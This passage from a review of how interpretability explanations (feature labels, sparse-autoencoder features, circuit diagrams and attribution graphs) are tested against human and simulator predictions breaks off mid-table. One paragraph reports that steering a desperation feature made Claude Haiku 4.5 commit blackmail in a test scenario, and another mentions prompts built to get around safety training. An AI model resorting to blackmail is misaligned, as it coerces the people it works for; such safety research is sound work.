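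These rules serve as a no-explanation baseline for model simulators. Chen also tested simulators with labels shuffled among features. For this test, he cut ordinary web text at random points so that a word's position would not help predict whether a feature was active. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The labels therefore carried information about when features were active, even though the absolute scores on the older data are hard to interpret.

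### Counting a label's errors

Huang and colleagues tested labels more directly by checking whether each unit was active on everything that fitted its label and on nothing else. They chose 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences and measured the unit's activity. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the material by hand and excluded mistakes and ambiguous cases.

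The unit was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, but only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the label. One unit labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels tested were among GPT-4's best. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores did not have fewer errors, although the scores covered too narrow a range to conclude much about labels in general.

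The test was strict because it counted any activity above zero as active. A label that perfectly described a unit's strong activity could still fail if the unit was weakly active on many other inputs. But the test is closer to what a reader needs than the simulation score, since a reader will apply the label to cases that its author did not choose.

Many labels were also too vague for a clear test. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the unit should be active on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contained "related to", and similar wording appeared in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Two careful readers could make different predictions from such a label. Huang and colleagues suggested that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language, though only people with the right training could then read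 them.

### Features that miss similar texts

The units in these studies may be the wrong things to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large list. These features usually have a clearer common theme than single units do, but a feature may not be active everywhere its theme appears.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that also activate it. GPT-4.1-mini was not shown a label for this measurement, so a badly worded label could not have caused a low result. In early trials, adding an automatically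 generated label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

The main test used features from the model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The true share with low sensitivity could be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that often stopped responding when their example texts were shortened. Average sensitivity also fell as the number of features increased, so the problem may be worse in larger autoencoders.

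People then checked whether the apparent failures were real. They read several texts that activated a feature, plus one more text whose source they did not know, and rated how closely that text matched the others.

| Extra text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
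| Text generated for a different feature | 16 | All "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

People could hardly distinguish the texts that activated the feature from those that did not. Someone who predicted activity from the theme alone would therefore have been wrong about most of the texts that did not activate it. The study does not measure how accurately people predict activity, because the raters judged only similarity. It is still one of the few studies in which people judged individual cases for features in a language model.

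Some prediction failures follow a rule that a better label could include. In feature absorption, a general feature such as "math" stays inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Readers could predict this if they knew about both features, but not from the label "math" alone.

### The dispute over readable units

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on single units too early. He had started the OpenAI labelling project, which found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure, and he now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. With better tools, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of what they call neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

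According to Cammarata, when a unit seems to have unrelated functions, it is often because its original function gradually spread to related things. One unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that letter pair. In other cases, the tools created the false impression. A unit for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, and the tool had analyzed only the preceding words.

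Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts. The Titanic unit also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the label "Titanic" is correct if only strong activity counts but wrong about these inputs if any activity counts. The choice of threshold helps explain why his estimate is so far from the error rates that Huang and colleagues found, although the models and tools also differ. In vision networks, people's accuracy fell sharply when the test images were less extreme, so a label that is right about strong activity may not help a reader with ordinary inputs.

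A second Goodfire post makes a more direct claim about prediction. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises its three arguments:

- Removing the weakest 92% of unit activity in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.
- Most units have only one combination of a context in which they are active and a reason for being active.
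- Automatic labels can predict how units behave.

Removing weak activity has only a small effect, which somewhat supports Cammarata's focus on strong activity. But the 2.9% is an average, so weak activity could still matter for particular prompts.

In the same November post, testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used. Because explanations are most valuable in unfamiliar situations, testingthewaters argued, labels should also be tested on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. testingthewaters offered no evidence that the labels would fail on such texts, but the question is reasonable, because each apparent meaning of unit 221 in BERT looked convincing until the researchers changed the collection of texts. testingthewaters also proposed comparing an explanation with what someone could predict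 "just by reading the prompt", a baseline without an explanation.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A reader may be able to predict a feature's activity perfectly without knowing what the feature does. OpenAI gave the example of a unit that is active on periods. The unit might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. A reader with the label "periods" could predict the unit's activity without error but not the effect of switching it off.

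Bills and colleagues had a way to bring effects into the score. They replaced a unit's true activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed. They compared this with the change when they replaced the activity with its average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activity / change with average activity)

A score of 1 means that the predictions left the output unchanged, and 0 means that they were no better than using the average activity. The score measures whether errors in the predicted activity matter to the network, but not whether the label lets anyone predict the effect on the output. It also took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the simple correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute.

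Huang and colleagues tested how units affect a model's output by copying their activity from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024" and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain units carry the year, then copying their activity from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "2001". They ran such tests with numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, including the capitals of countries. They ranked the units by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept being tested, then swapped the activity of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

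On most tasks, changing units with matching labels affected the model's answers no more than changing units chosen at random. The labels did better than chance on numbers, but still much worse than a simple method that chose the units whose activity best tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which changing a single unit was enough to change the answer in the expected way.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read a circuit from labels of single units, but it does not show that the labels were wrong about activity. Bills and colleagues set out to describe only which inputs activate a unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a separate score for explanations of the effects of changing a feature, and reported that this approach could explain some features that activity-based scores had missed. Attribution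 graphs also use both kinds of label, such as "mentions of Texas" for an input and "say a capital" for an effect on the output.

Researchers often check a label by steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a feature's activity and watching the output. For example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street. Its normal answer was "Walk". When they set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activity, the answer became "Walk across the bridge".

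Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results with public features for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. They used a different model from Anthropic's, and their results do not show that steering is equally fragile everywhere. But if the same feature can have different effects at different strengths, a reader cannot tell from a short label which effect to expect. A fair prediction question would have to state the strength of the change and show the whole prompt, and the reader would need examples of what similar changes had done.

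### Whether simulators can replace people

The evidence on labels rests on people to very different degrees:

| Study | What people did | What models or programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Looked for patterns in sentences | Measured activity |
| Bills and colleagues | Wrote labels and said which they preferred | Wrote labels and predicted activity |
| Huang and colleagues | Checked the test material | Wrote test phrases and measured activity and effects |
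| Tian and colleagues | Rated the similarity of 102 texts | Wrote texts and measured activity |
| Chen | Nothing | Predicted activity and judged marked words |

None of these studies reports an explanation gain for people who use a label to predict a feature's activity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that people have judged many labels for vision networks but have mostly checked only whether a label matches the images that produce the highest activations. The value of the simulator results therefore depends on how well simulators match people, and researchers have studied that match mainly with other kinds of explanation.

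Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built simulators called SimEvals. These are small machine learning models, not language models, which the researchers trained to answer the same questions as people from the same information. They compared the results on three tasks:

- Predicting a model's output, with human results from Hase and Bansal's study of incomes.
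- Predicting whether a model's output would rise if one input increased.
- Detecting that someone had replaced missing ages in the training data with the average age.

For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 people online, 20 per condition. The table gives the explanation gains in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. The simulators' figures come from the versions with the most data. An additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and these curves are the explanation.

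| Task | Explanation | Gain for SimEvals | Gain for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | LIME | +11 | +11 |
| Output | Anchor | +5 | +5 |
| Effect of an increase | LIME | +39 | +21 |
| Effect of an increase | Shapley values | +5 | −7 |
| Effect of an increase | Additive model | +3 | −3 |
| Missing ages | Shapley values | +33 | +27 |
| Missing ages | Additive model | +33 | +24 |
| Missing ages | LIME | +9 | +7 |

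Whenever an explanation gave the simulators a large advantage, it helped people too. The close match in the first two rows is partly luck, since the human accuracies were uncertain by 7 to 9 points and the simulator with LIME had already reached 100%. Small gains for the simulators did not reliably carry over to people. Simulators and people also differed widely in accuracy. On the second task with LIME, the simulator was right 99.7% of the time and people 69.4%. Only some people learned to use LIME's weights. The researchers recommended using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

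A trained simulator measures whether an explanation contains the information needed for an answer. A language model might be a closer substitute for a person because it has to read the explanation as a person would. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested this with yes/no questions about unusual scenarios, on topics such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. The questions had no objectively correct answers, so general knowledge was less useful. GPT-4 received ten examples of another model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new question.

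The researchers first checked that a good explanation could improve GPT-4's predictions. They built a simple artificial model whose workings they knew and measured the distance between GPT-4's predictions and the model's true probabilities, where 0 is perfect. The distance was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of the model and 0.16 with its exact weights. But when GPT-4 predicted the answers of two real language models, none of four standard kinds of explanation reliably helped. The average distance for one model was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

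Ten people, each working for 40 hours, then made predictions for a sample of 375 of these questions. Overall, no explanation clearly helped them either. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two tests would also agree if both were too insensitive to detect a benefit. The results differed on some topics, such as hiring decisions, where people predicted better with the model's written reasons and with lists of influential words, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people for almost every combination of topic and explanation. A simulator that learns a lot from the examples needs explanations less, so tests that use it can miss a benefit that people would get.

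Language models can also overstate how much an explanation helps people. In the January 2026 study of self-explanations, the language models acting as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did and often disagreed with them. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* had found much better agreement. When GPT-4 inferred a model's answers from its explanations, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3 agreed with them less often. On the dataset about preferred replies, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another, so the researchers used it there in place of people. Both studies concern written reasons, and an explanation may not help a simulator and a person equally even when they agree on individual answers.

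In vision networks, researchers checked their automatic score by using it to predict which units people would find easy, then testing new people on those units. Nobody has published an equivalent check for feature labels in language models. The closest finding is that people preferred labels with higher simulation scores, but they did not have to predict anything.

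## Testing circuit diagrams and attribution graphs, 2020 to 2026

The links in a circuit diagram should help a reader predict how changing one part will affect later parts. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing how accurately people with and without a circuit diagram of a language model predict the model's outputs or the effects of interventions. Researchers have instead asked people to rate circuits, checked their own diagrams, watched people use interactive tools, and had a language model make the predictions.

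### Ratings of circuits

The studies in which people judged whole circuits used circuits from vision networks. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi recruited 33 people to judge them. Their method starts with a unit that responds unusually strongly to a photograph. It links this unit to one in the next layer if switching off the first lowers the second's activity enough and the images that most activate each unit overlap enough. It then repeats the search from each new unit. One photograph can yield many circuits. For example, a picture of a scoreboard gave 17, including some that the researchers described as sky, flags and a clock.

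On a five-point scale, participants rated the circuits 3.65 on average for relevance to the photograph and 4.0 for covering its various concepts. Circuits for several photographs at once scored 4.45 for representing them all. More than 90% of participants found the links appropriate, but this agreement is less impressive because the method had already discarded links between units whose top images had little in common. The remaining linked units would look related whether or not people could tell which links mattered most to the network.

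In one example from Kwon and colleagues, the network mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Switching off units in a circuit full of soccer-ball images raised the network's score for the correct breed. The researchers could have turned this into a prediction test by showing participants several circuits and asking which one would raise that score most when switched off.

Other researchers have explained circuits in sentences. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model outputs "Mary", partly using attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. Mahale identified six important heads and had a language model explain their role. According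 to one explanation, a head gave 66.5% of its attention to Mary and 7.0% to John.

These explanations scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for sentences from a fixed template. But the score only measured whether an explanation named specific heads, gave percentages, and mentioned the prediction and both people. Switching off the cited heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 22% on average, apparently because other heads act as backups. Someone who read a correct list of these heads would probably have wrongly expected the model to fail without them. Mahale lists the lack of any human evaluation as a limitation.

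### Researchers testing their own accounts

Researchers can test their understanding of a circuit by trying to rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues studied units in Inception V1 that respond to curves. They worked out from the network's weights how earlier units combine to detect a curve, then set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the same principles. The artificial units responded to synthetic curves much like the original ones across a range of sizes and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well.

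Rebuilding a circuit is much harder than answering a two-option question, because the builder has to choose a value for every weight and can't rely on a vague account. But someone who knows about image processing could probably write a curve detector without having seen Inception V1. To find out how much the circuit account contributed, researchers would need to compare the copy with a baseline detector written by such a person without the account.

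The researchers who developed attribution graphs tested their graphs by predicting the effects of interventions and then intervening, as in the Dallas example. Ameisen and colleagues did this for several other prompts. In one, an 18-layer language model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the diagram, each of the last three words promotes a group of features for its first letter, and these groups promote "say DAG". The researchers reversed the activity of one group at a time and checked the groups that should change according to the diagram. Inhibiting a word's features weakened the features for its initial. A group labelled "say DA_" weakened when they inhibited the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics".

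For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the diagram had two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the athlete's name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either path had a large effect on the output but a smaller one on the other path, as expected of parallel paths. In a single chain, suppressing the earlier part would have weakened the later part too.

In a third case, the diagram helps a reader predict which digit of an answer will change, but not the exact answer. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95. The diagram has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became 8, which is what adding 9 to 9 would give. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model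 output 91. A reader might have predicted 92 from the first result, by assuming that the model replaces a missing digit with a copy of the other one, since 6 plus 6 is 12. A test that asked people to choose between 91 and 92 would therefore miss what the diagram does help them predict.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their results across prompts as generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. This is good evidence that many of the links are real, but weaker evidence that the diagrams help readers, because the people who made the predictions had also drawn the diagrams. They had examined the underlying features and the full graphs, so they knew far more than a reader who sees only a few boxes. They grouped the features by hand according to the point they wanted to make about the mechanism, and they could change these groups until publication. In the acronym test,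 they also chose, for each intervention, the range of layers that most suppressed the output.

The published checks also don't include a count of right and wrong predictions, and nobody tried to make the same predictions without a graph. Some would have been easy, since most people who follow sport would guess that suppressing features for Michael Jordan makes "basketball" less likely. New readers who commit to an answer before seeing the result can't benefit from private knowledge or from later adjustments to the diagram.

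Another problem is that the published examples were successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a reader study that used only the published examples would reveal little about a typical graph. If diagrams added 8 points to accuracy for a quarter of prompts and nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 2 points. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the estimate is also subjective. It reflects whether the people who developed the method felt they understood the graphs.

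Readers may also score poorly because the diagram is wrong or incomplete, which was not a possibility in the studies where people ran small models by hand. With the usual settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes in a graph by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Their graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to draw information from. Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of how faithfully attribution graphs describe the original model.

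### People using interactive tools

Some tools let people change a feature and see what happens to the output. Their developers have tested them with users, but have mostly measured whether people liked the tools and how they reasoned with them.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built *ConceptViz*, a tool for finding and testing features in language models. A user enters a concept, browses features with similar labels, checks which words activate a feature, and then raises or lowers its activity to see how the model's text changes. In one demonstration, an expert used the tool to find a mistake in a feature's label. The feature was labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" but was also active when "plant" meant a factory.

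The user study had 12 computer science students, all with some experience researching language models. They had 20 minutes of training, spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and explored a concept of their choice for another 20. They then rated ten statements about the tool from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. They gave an average rating of 4.58 to the statement that the tool let them observe a feature's causal effect on the output.

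Li and colleagues conclude that the tool helps researchers build more accurate mental models of features, but they did not measure this accuracy. The study had no comparison group, and participants did not have to predict the effect of a change before making it. Participants rated their own understanding and satisfaction, and in other studies such ratings were poor substitutes for a prediction test.

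Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers while they corrected mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first task, writing on an image caused CLIP to misclassify it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's guess about the person's job towards lower-status work. Participants first saw a list of the features that contributed most to each answer. They then received a slider for each feature, with a setting *m* between −1 and 1:

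new activity = original activity × (1 + *m*)

A setting of −1 removes the feature and a setting of 1 doubles its activity.

All eight participants corrected both mistakes, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first task and 1.5 in the second, but one fixed the first mistake on the fourth attempt without identifying the problem or the feature responsible. Only one participant understood what the slider did, and four thought it adjusted the network's weights. With immediate feedback, people can find a successful intervention by trial and error, so success does not show that they could have predicted its effect.

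Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both mistakes were also easy to diagnose from the images alone. Participants might have been able to explain the first without any list of features, because the misleading word was visible in the picture.

In the interviews, six participants stated a causal hypothesis before moving a slider. One expected that weakening a feature would change the answer to "CEO", and it did. Six participants said afterwards that they based their trust on how the model had responded, whereas two had earlier based strong trust on how plausible the explanation seemed. The model's responses are a better basis for trust, but everyone used the sliders second, so familiarity with the tasks may have contributed to the change. If the researchers had asked for a prediction before every slider movement, the sessions would also have measured predictive understanding.

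Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had measured how such interventions affect users. One was *ConceptViz*. In the other, Diallo and colleagues asked 190 people to rate the emotion in text from a language model after raising its emotional intensity. The ratings showed that people noticed the change, but did not show that they could predict it. More interviews may follow. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to talk for 15 to 30 minutes about their experiences and difficulties with mechanistic interpretability, but mentions no prediction task.

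A circuit experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, comes closer to scoring a person's predictions. The researchers trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. An automatic method then produced a circuit of 67 features in the small language model Pythia-70M. A human annotator inspected each feature and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

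Switching off the features the annotator chose raised accuracy for the group on which the classifier did worst from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random features left it unchanged. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the annotator's choices raised the figure from 18.2% to 50.0%. Each choice was in effect a prediction that the classifier did not need a feature, and the results suggest that many of these predictions were right. But the annotator knew both the intended task and the misleading cue, and judged the features one at a time. The circuit determined which features to inspect, but the annotator did not need to follow any links between them.

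### Whether links add anything to labels

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, contains the most direct comparison of labels with links. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the predictions. The researchers wanted to know why features that look alike can have different effects. For example, two features, A and B, were active on the word "green" in the prompt "What is the color of grass?", and both directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting Feature B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A changed nothing.

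Feature A mainly promoted features for the hexadecimal codes of web colours, while Feature B promoted features for naming colours in many languages, including one for saying the word "green". This suggested that Feature A would matter when the answer was a hex code. The researchers asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

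To see whether links help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score is the position of the correct feature, rescaled so that first place is 0 and last place is 1:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

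Shi and colleagues note that random ranking would score 0.5 on average. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders. The last column of the table gives the published scores as average positions in a group of four.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Position out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.34 |
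| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 2.50 |

Adding the links improved the ranking, but even with all the information, the correct feature ranked about second out of four on average. Anthropic calls the improvement modest and the problem far from solved.

Ten groups are also too few for a precise result. For random rankings of ten groups of four, the standard error of the average would be about 0.04 if every repeated ranking were independent, and about 0.12 if Opus 4.7 always ranked a group the same way. The true standard error is probably between these values. The two scores without links are therefore consistent with guessing. The score of 0.355 would be clearly better than guessing with the smaller standard error, but not with the larger one. Links helped both with and without the list of promoted words, but these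 two comparisons used the same ten groups, so they are not independent.

Scores without links were low partly because the researchers deliberately chose features with similar descriptions. Readers of an ordinary diagram more often have to distinguish features such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which they can do from the labels alone. The experiment suggests that links can help when labels are too similar to distinguish features, but it does not show how much links add to a typical diagram.

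These links also differed from those in an attribution graph, which describe a single prompt. The researchers ranked downstream features by a measure that averages over many texts. Ameisen and colleagues had introduced it to solve a problem with the raw strength of a connection, which can be large between two features that are never active together. Such a connection has no effect in practice. If *V* is the raw strength, *a* the activity of the source feature and *b* the activity of the target, the adjusted strength is:

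adjusted strength = *V* × mean(*a* × *b*) / mean(*b*)

The fraction is the average activity of the source, weighted toward the moments when the target is most active. A connection with a raw strength of 2 has an adjusted strength of 0 if its two features are never active together. It would rank below a connection with a raw strength of only 0.5 whose source has an average activity of 4 by this measure, since that connection's adjusted strength is 2.

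Ameisen and colleagues warn that this adjustment can make an extremely weak connection appear strong if the two features are often active together. It also handles inhibition poorly. A reader who treats the adjusted links as purely causal may therefore predict some effects that do not occur.

The experiment does not show how the links helped. Each downstream feature came with its own description, so a list containing "say green" could have worked as a better label for Feature B, without Opus 4.7 needing to follow a chain of causes. A useful control would give each feature the downstream list of another feature in its group. If the links are informative, these swapped lists should make the ranking worse. Even a clear result would not show whether links help human readers, because language models and people often benefit differently from the same explanation.

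Anthropic also reports a case that could matter for safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises a well-known blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation that the researchers examined, only one had downstream links that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were linked to discussing it. Raising the activity of that feature, but not of the others, made the model commit blackmail. The result matched what the links suggested, but this is a single case, and the researchers were again testing their own interpretation.

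### Scores for groups of features

Two studies of automatic labelling scored the boxes of a circuit diagram separately from its links. In the ADAG study, Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model label eight groups of units in a Dallas circuit. Simulator models then read the labels and predicted which words in a prompt contribute to each group's activity and which output words the group promotes. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values.

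For the words that contribute to activity, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the language model's 0.774. For the promoted words, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the language model's 0.812. Labels for what a group does can therefore be quite informative, at least to a simulator. However, the comparison favoured the language model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each label, as judged by the same score. The simulators also made predictions for the same prompts that the label writers had used, so the scores do not measure whether a label would help with a new prompt.

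Patel and colleagues compared feature groups that people had made in 15 attribution graphs with groups made by GPT-5 mini. A language model wrote a short description of each group and then took two tests. In one, it had to pick which of ten described features belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated one of the group's features.

| Groups made by | Correct feature picked | Correct texts identified |
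|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random selection | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| No groups (guessing) | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini grouped features by their written descriptions, so it's not surprising that such descriptions identified the members well. People sometimes group features for other reasons. In the acronym diagram, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt. A group like this could be very useful for following the circuit and still score poorly if its members' descriptions differ.

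Patel and colleagues' software did not use the links between features, yet it scored as well as people or better. These tests therefore cannot show whether a diagram helps readers follow a mechanism. The researchers also acknowledge that, on arithmetic prompts, the software's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the circuit.

### An illustrative study with readers

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It would randomly assign people to four groups that answer the same questions about a language model:

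| Group | What people see in addition to the prompt and question |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Labels only | The labelled boxes from the diagram, in random order |
| True diagram | The same boxes in their proper places, with the correct arrows |
| Sham diagram | The same boxes, with arrows that connect the wrong ones |

The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the labels, and the difference between the labels-only and true-diagram groups would measure the added effect of the arrows and layout. If the true and sham diagrams helped equally, the benefit would come from the labels or from having a diagram to study, not from the particular links. If participants did better with the true diagram than with the sham, but no better than with labels alone, the most likely explanation would be that false arrows hurt performance rather than that true arrows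 helped.

The researchers would draw the diagrams before running the test interventions and would not revise the diagrams afterward. They would choose prompts at random from several kinds of task instead of selecting the clearest graphs. They could create the answer key with the public website Neuronpedia. Its users can intervene on single features or whole groups directly in an attribution graph, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

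Each question would describe an intervention, including its strength, and offer two possible outputs. In half of the questions, the original output would remain the model's top output. Some questions should involve features with similar labels but different links, like the two "green" features, because the arrows are most likely to matter there. The questions should match the level of detail in the diagram. For the addition prompt, a fair question would be whether the final digit or the tens digit changes. After each answer, people would state the probability that they were right.

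To calculate how many people the study needs, suppose that 60% of answers are correct without an explanation and 68% with the true diagram. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, with a two-sided test. If the answers are independent, the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.68 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.68 − 0.60)² ≈ 560

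If instead each person answers 20 questions and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

This gives about 1,092 answers, or 55 people per group and 220 in total. With a correlation of 0.10, the study would need about 82 people per group.

Comparing labels alone with the true diagram could require many more people. If labels alone brought accuracy to 64%, the arrows could add only 4 of the 8 points, and detecting that would take about 215 people in each group. A study with 12 people per group, the number who tested *ConceptViz*, could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

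These calculations treat the questions as fixed. Twenty questions about two or three circuits could produce a precise result for those circuits but little information about others, so the researchers would need a larger pool of questions and would give each person a random selection. They would also have to teach people to read the diagrams, since online volunteers have probably never seen an attribution graph and a short tutorial might not be enough. Including some interpretability researchers would help show whether a low score came from the diagram or from a lack of practice.

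Recruiting enough people should be feasible, since more than 1,900 took part in the largest study of single units in vision networks. Producing enough good diagrams and checking the interventions behind every question may be harder.

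## Whether a good prediction score shows useful understanding, 2020 to 2026

The illustrative study would show whether a circuit diagram makes people's predictions more accurate, but researchers disagree about what such a result would prove. Some consider accurate prediction the best available evidence of understanding. Others object that people can predict a model's behavior without understanding it, or understand it and still predict badly. A more practical view is that an explanation is worth having only if it helps someone do a job, such as finding a fault in a model.

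### The argument for prediction

A circuit explanation makes causal claims, which imply what would happen if the causes changed. A reader who accepts the Dallas diagram but has no idea what replacing the "Texas" features would do has learned the names of some parts but not their functions. On this view, counterfactual questions directly test the knowledge that a causal explanation should provide.

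Unlike a feeling of understanding, a prediction can also be shown to be wrong. If a reader predicts "Sacramento" and the model outputs something else, everyone can see the mistake.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues recommended a human prediction task as part of a wider standard for the field. They complained that researchers often report only their best examples, leave out comparisons with simpler methods, and give more attention to whether people can follow an explanation than to whether it is true of the model. Their standard has five parts:

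- Attribution faithfulness: the importance that a method assigns to a part matches the effect of changing that part.
- Completeness: the identified parts account for most of the behaviour.
- Stability: the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as rewording a prompt.
- Causal validity: the behaviour fails without the identified parts, continues when only they are active, and is the main thing they affect.
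- Human interpretability: people can understand the explanation and use it.

For human interpretability, the survey proposes four tasks. In the prediction task, people see an explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and researchers compare their accuracy with the baseline without explanation. In the other three, people identify the cause of a model's error, propose a fix, or interpret the same material independently so that researchers can measure how well they agree. The measure for fixes has the same form as the explanation gain:

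debugging utility = P(error fixed, with explanation) − P(error fixed, without explanation)

The prediction task covers new inputs and does not mention interventions on internal parts, so people could do well by learning about the subject of the prompts, which is a weakness in a test of circuits. The survey's advice on circuits is also less demanding than its general standard. Its suggested priorities for judging how interpretable circuits are to humans are descriptions of the circuit and the trade-off between the circuit's size and how much it explains, neither of which requires people to make predictions.

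Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are slow and expensive, and that participants' expertise can distort the results. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert in the model's subject, and vice versa.

### Predicting without knowing the mechanism

People can often predict what a language model will do by assuming that it thinks as they do. Models learn from human writing, so this assumption is often right, and it requires no knowledge of features or circuits. Researchers usually respond by subtracting the score people get without an explanation and by including cases in which the model departs from common sense. If common sense gives the right prediction for 80 of 100 questions, an explanation can improve predictions only on the other 20.

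| Invented figures | Common sense is right (80 questions) | Common sense is wrong (20 questions) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who relies on common sense | 80 correct | 0 correct | 80% |
| Reader who has learned from a diagram | 76 correct | 14 correct | 90% |

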